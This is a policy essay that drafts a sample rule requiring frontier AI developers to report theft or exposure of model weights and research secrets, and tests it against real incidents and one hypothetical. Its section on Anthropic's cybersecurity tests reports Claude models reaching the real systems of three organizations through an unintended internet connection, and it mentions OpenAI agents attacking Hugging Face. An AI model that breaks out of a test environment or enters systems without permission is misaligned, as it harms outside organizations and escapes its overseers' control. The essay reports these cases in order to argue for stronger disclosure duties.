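> **1. Developers.** This rule applies to any company that uses more than 10^26 computing operations a year for AI research and training. A supplier that holds such a company's covered information must tell the company immediately about any event described in section 3.
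>
> **2. Covered information** means:
>
> (a) the weights of a general-purpose AI model, including copies saved during training; and
>
> (b) non-public information about any of the following:
> - a model's architecture or training algorithm
> - methods of selecting, cleaning, generating or mixing training data, and the resulting datasets
> - methods of improving a model after its initial training
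> - methods of making a trained model cheaper, faster or more capable in use
> - experimental results that show how performance changes with model size, data or computing power.
>
> Information under (b) counts only if the developer:
> - has listed it in its confidential register,
> - would have had to list it at the next update, or
> - has reasonable grounds to believe that it would let a competent developer reach a given level of performance with at least 50 percent less computing power, or at least three months sooner, than publicly known methods would allow.
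>
> **3. Reportable events.** An event is reportable if a person or an AI model, without permission or beyond the permission given:
>
> (a) copied covered information or moved it outside the developer's control,
>
> (b) gained access to it, or
>
> (c) gained credentials or control of a system that would have allowed access.
>
> The accidental release of files that contain covered information is also reportable. Access under (b) is not reportable if the developer can show a low probability that anyone copied the information. The developer cannot show this by pointing to missing logs.
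>
> **4. Exceptions.** The rule does not cover good-faith access by staff within their authority, answers that a public service gave to a customer, information that a person carries only in memory, or tests in which a model stays inside the test environment.
>
> **5. Deadlines.** The developer must send a first notice within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that a reportable event has occurred, or within 24 hours if the intruder still has access or used a flaw that other developers probably share. If the event falls only under 3(c) and neither 24-hour condition applies, the developer has 30 days. A fuller report is due 30 days after the first notice.
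>
> **6. Distillation.** Each quarter, the developer must summarize any group of coordinated accounts, opened with false information, that collected more than a million answers to train another model.
>
> **7. Recipient.** Reports go confidentially to CISA, which must forward them to the FBI the same day and warn other developers without naming the victim or describing the stolen research. Nobody may use a report as evidence against the developer except to enforce this rule. A developer that knowingly conceals an event loses this protection.
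>
> **8. Public statement.** Within 180 days of the first notice, a developer that has established that someone copied covered information must publish when this happened, whether it involved weights or design secrets, and whether the weakness is fixed. CISA may postpone the statement by 90 days at a time.
>
> **9. Employees.** No company may punish anyone who reports a suspected event to CISA or Congress in good faith.

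### Linwei Ding's theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account on May 21, 2022. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he pasted material from Google's documents into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. By May 2, 2023, he had uploaded more than 1,000 files about Google's custom AI chips, the systems that connect thousands of chips, and the software that runs them as one supercomputer.

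Google first noticed a problem in December 2023, after Ding uploaded more files to a second personal account while he was in China. He told an investigator that he had uploaded them as evidence of his own work, and on December 8 he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy. Google did not find his earlier uploads until about December 29, after it learned that he had presented himself in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese startup. The first of these had gone unnoticed for 19 months, although Google was able to find them by checking its own activity records.

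The FBI searched Ding's home on January 6, 2024, so it had evidently heard about the theft within about a week. Google said it cooperated with law enforcement, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The case became public in March 2024, when prosecutors charged Ding.

No disclosure law clearly required Google to tell anyone. The SEC's Item 1.05 had just taken effect, but a loss of $1 billion would have been less than 0.1% of the market value of Google's parent, Alphabet, which was about $1.75 trillion according to the indictment. If the part of Google that employed Ding held a security clearance, it would have had to report possible espionage to the FBI.

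The trial is a good argument against requiring proof of a foreign government's involvement before a company must report an incident. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. He then sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. Prosecutors had Ding's devices and accounts for two years before the trial and still could not prove that intent or knowledge to the judge's satisfaction, so a company's security team is unlikely to do it in three days.

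A rule that required disclosure only after harm would have done no better. Ding's lawyer told the jury that his client had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). If that is true, the theft may never have harmed anyone. The defense also disputed that the documents were trade secrets. The jury rejected that argument, but a company that wanted to stay silent could make it too if the disclosure rule used the trade-secret definition.

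If the second set of uploads contained covered information, the sample rule would have required Google to report it by December 11. According to the evidence at trial, Ding downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned on December 26. An investigator who received a report on December 11 might have checked Ding's other accounts before the download.

But the sample rule might not have applied, because its list covers models, data and experiments, and most of what Ding took concerned chips and data-center software. A method of running models faster could fall under "cheaper, faster or more capable in use", but the design of a network card probably could not.

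### The Claude Code release

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its coding assistant, with a file that gave anyone access to the program's source code. The Hacker News (2026) put the exposed code at nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Security researcher Chaofan Shou posted the discovery on X, and within hours people had copied all the code to public repositories, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026).

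Anthropic confirmed the release the same day and withdrew the version. It told VentureBeat that the mistake was a packaging issue, "not a security breach", and that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Competitors got the code for the tool that surrounds the model, a product with annualized revenue of $2.5 billion according to VentureBeat, but not the model's weights or training methods.

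No law is known to have required the announcement. Anthropic was still privately held, the state frontier laws cover only weights, and, according to the company, the incident involved no personal data that would trigger a breach notice.

The sample rule covers accidental releases, and software that makes a model better at programming is arguably a method of making it "more capable in use". Whether the rule required disclosure would then depend on how Anthropic had classified the code in its register. It already shipped a compressed form of the program to every user, so it might reasonably have left the code out of the highest category.

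### Mythos and distillation

In April 2026, a few members of a private online forum gained access to Mythos, an Anthropic model, on the day the company announced it would release the model only to a limited number of companies for testing. They used it regularly afterward, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that one member was a third-party contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had seen no sign of the activity spreading further (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

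It is unclear whether Anthropic knew about the access before journalists asked, and nothing suggests that the company had to disclose it. The users could query the model, but they are not reported to have reached its weights, and nobody was hurt. For the same reasons, the sample rule would not have required a report either. This result is uncomfortable because Anthropic considered the model dangerous in the wrong hands and had restricted it for that reason.

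Distillation also copies a model's abilities without taking its weights. Anthropic published its findings on the distillation campaigns it attributed to three Chinese firms, though no law clearly required it to. The sample rule would require a confidential quarterly summary of the larger campaigns. Anthropic's public account was probably more useful to other developers than such a summary would have been, so the rule's main benefit would be getting reports from companies that had published nothing.

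### The incidents in Anthropic's own tests

After OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents on July 23, 2026, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A week later, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations. An outside partner's test environment had an internet connection it should not have had, and the models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation.

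The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic lost nothing of its own. *The Courtesy Regime*, by harmoniousdiscourse, reports that the three organizations lost control of parts of their systems and that two of them had not noticed.

That essay argues that no law required either OpenAI or Anthropic to disclose anything in July. This is too strong for OpenAI, because California's law may have required it to disclose. The claim is probably right about Anthropic under the state laws, because the incidents injured nobody and the company found no model that had deliberately tried to escape. Breach-notification laws would not have helped much, because they put the duty to report on the organization that holds the personal data, and that organization cannot report an intrusion it has not noticed.

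### A hypothetical theft of weights by a foreign government

Suppose that on Monday, May 3, 2027, a publicly traded American developer finds that hackers working for a foreign government have copied the weights of its best released model. The hackers no longer have access, and nobody has yet used the copy to hurt anyone.

California, New York and Illinois would require no report. If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it should tell the European AI Office by about May 8. It would also have to tell the FBI if it held a security clearance, and investors if it judged the theft material. Unless CISA's rule is in force by then, a developer without a clearance might not have to tell any American security agency, even if it had to tell the European AI Office.

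The sample rule and CISA's proposed rule would both require a notice to CISA by May 6, so in this case the sample rule would mostly add the warning to other developers and the later public statement.

### Incidents against rules

The table assumes that every rule was in force at the time and that CISA's proposal had been adopted unchanged. It also assumes that each developer was large enough to be covered, publicly listed in the United States and cleared for classified work. "Defense rules" means the contractors' clause and the duty to report possible espionage. The Hugging Face row shows whether OpenAI would have had to report.

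| Incident | California breach law | SEC Item 1.05 | CIRCIA proposal | Defense rules | State frontier laws | Sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | No: no listed personal data | Arguable: value unknown | Arguable: amount taken unknown | Arguable: possible espionage | No: no weights | Arguable: depends on the discussions |
| Ding | No: no listed personal data | Arguable: small next to Alphabet | Yes: sensitive files copied to a personal account | Arguable: possible espionage | No: no weights | Arguable: mostly chips and systems |
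| Claude Code | No: no listed personal data | Arguable: may be immaterial | Arguable: nobody broke in | No: no defense data or spying | No: no weights | Arguable: depends on the register |
| Mythos | No: no listed personal data | Arguable: may be immaterial | Arguable: access through a vendor | No: no defense data or known spying | No: no injury | No: weights not reached |
| Distillation | No: no listed personal data | Arguable: may not be "unauthorized" | Arguable: weak without false identities | Arguable: if a state was involved | No: no weights taken | Yes: quarterly summary for large campaigns |
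| Hugging Face | No: duty falls on the data's holder | Arguable: may be immaterial | Arguable: most of the loss was Hugging Face's | No: no defense data | Arguable: possible deception | No: OpenAI's secrets not taken |
| Anthropic's tests | No: duty falls on the data's holder | No: Anthropic's systems unharmed | No: losses were other organizations' | No: no defense data | No: no injury or known deception | No: Anthropic's secrets not taken |
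| Weights copied by a state | No: no listed personal data | Arguable: very likely material | Yes: serious loss of confidentiality | Yes: espionage | No: no injury yet | Yes: weights copied |

California's breach law does worst, with a "no" for all eight incidents. The state frontier laws do little better, with one "arguable" and no "yes", although legislators wrote them for these companies. The sample rule has only two "yes" answers. It would probably have covered the 2023 breach, since a forum about a company's latest technologies is likely to contain at least one method that belongs on the register. That conclusion depends on the assumption about size, because OpenAI's total computing in 2023 may have been below 10^26 operations.

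### Unnecessary reports

If the Claude Code release counted, the developer would have had to notify CISA confidentially of what millions of people had already read on X. One extra sentence would fix this: "A developer that has publicly confirmed an accidental release may send CISA a copy of its statement as the first notice." The statement might leave out other files released in the same mistake, but this drawback is small because the developer would still have to submit the fuller report after 30 days.

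Employees who keep copies of their own work are a harder problem. An engineer who saves a registered design document to a personal drive before a performance review has moved it outside the developer's control, so the company must report the incident even though the engineer may mean no harm. A large developer could have many such cases a year, but nobody has published a count.

A drafter might therefore excuse the company if it recovers the file within 72 hours. Ding's case suggests that this exception has to be strict, because he gave the same innocent explanation and signed a false statement that he had deleted everything. The exception should apply only if the company has inspected the employee's devices and accounts and reviewed at least a year of transfers. These checks are intrusive, and some employees will refuse to open their personal accounts, in which case the company would have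 to report.

### Incidents the rule misses

Drafters could easily close the gap that Ding's case exposes by adding "the design of chips, networks and software that the developer uses to train or run models at large scale" to the list of design information. They would also have to change the savings test. The present test counts operations, so it would record no saving if a stolen chip design halved the price of each operation, even though that could cut the cost of a training run from $1 billion to $500 million. Replacing "50 percent less computing power" with "50 percent less cost" would fix this, although prices change faster than operation counts and leave more room for argument.

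The wider list would also cover secrets that matter mainly to competition in cloud computing. Reuters reported that some of the chip designs in Ding's case were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft. Widening the list still seems worthwhile, because Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

To cover the Mythos incident, the rule could add a fourth kind of event: "used a model that the developer had withheld from general release because of its dangerous capabilities". Without the limit to dangerous, withheld models, developers would have to report every customer who shared a password. Even with that limit, they would have to report some harmless curiosity, perhaps including that of the forum members in April. A developer could also avoid the duty by never describing a model as dangerous, so the clause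 would need to cover models found dangerous in the developer's own tests, whatever the developer told the public.

The July incidents call for a different duty because the victims were outsiders. A short clause would be enough: "A developer that learns that its model has entered another organization's systems without permission must tell that organization and CISA within 72 hours." This clause would fit better in a law about model behavior, and it could produce many notices as agents become more common. If no such law exists, it would be worth including here, because two of the three organizations in Anthropic's review did not know anyone had been in their systems.

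None of these changes helps unless the developer looks for incidents. Under the sample rule, the duty to disclose begins when a company learns the facts, so Google would have had nothing to disclose during the 19 months before it searched Ding's records, and neither would Anthropic between April and July. A rule could require developers to review the records of hazardous tests within 30 days and transfers of registered files every quarter. Anthropic published its findings from 141,006 runs a week after it started looking, which suggests that a large developer could manage the first review. The second would take more work and might still fail. Ding had disguised his uploads as ordinary notes, and a reviewer in the summer of 2022 would not have known about the job offer from a Chinese company that made the uploads suspicious.
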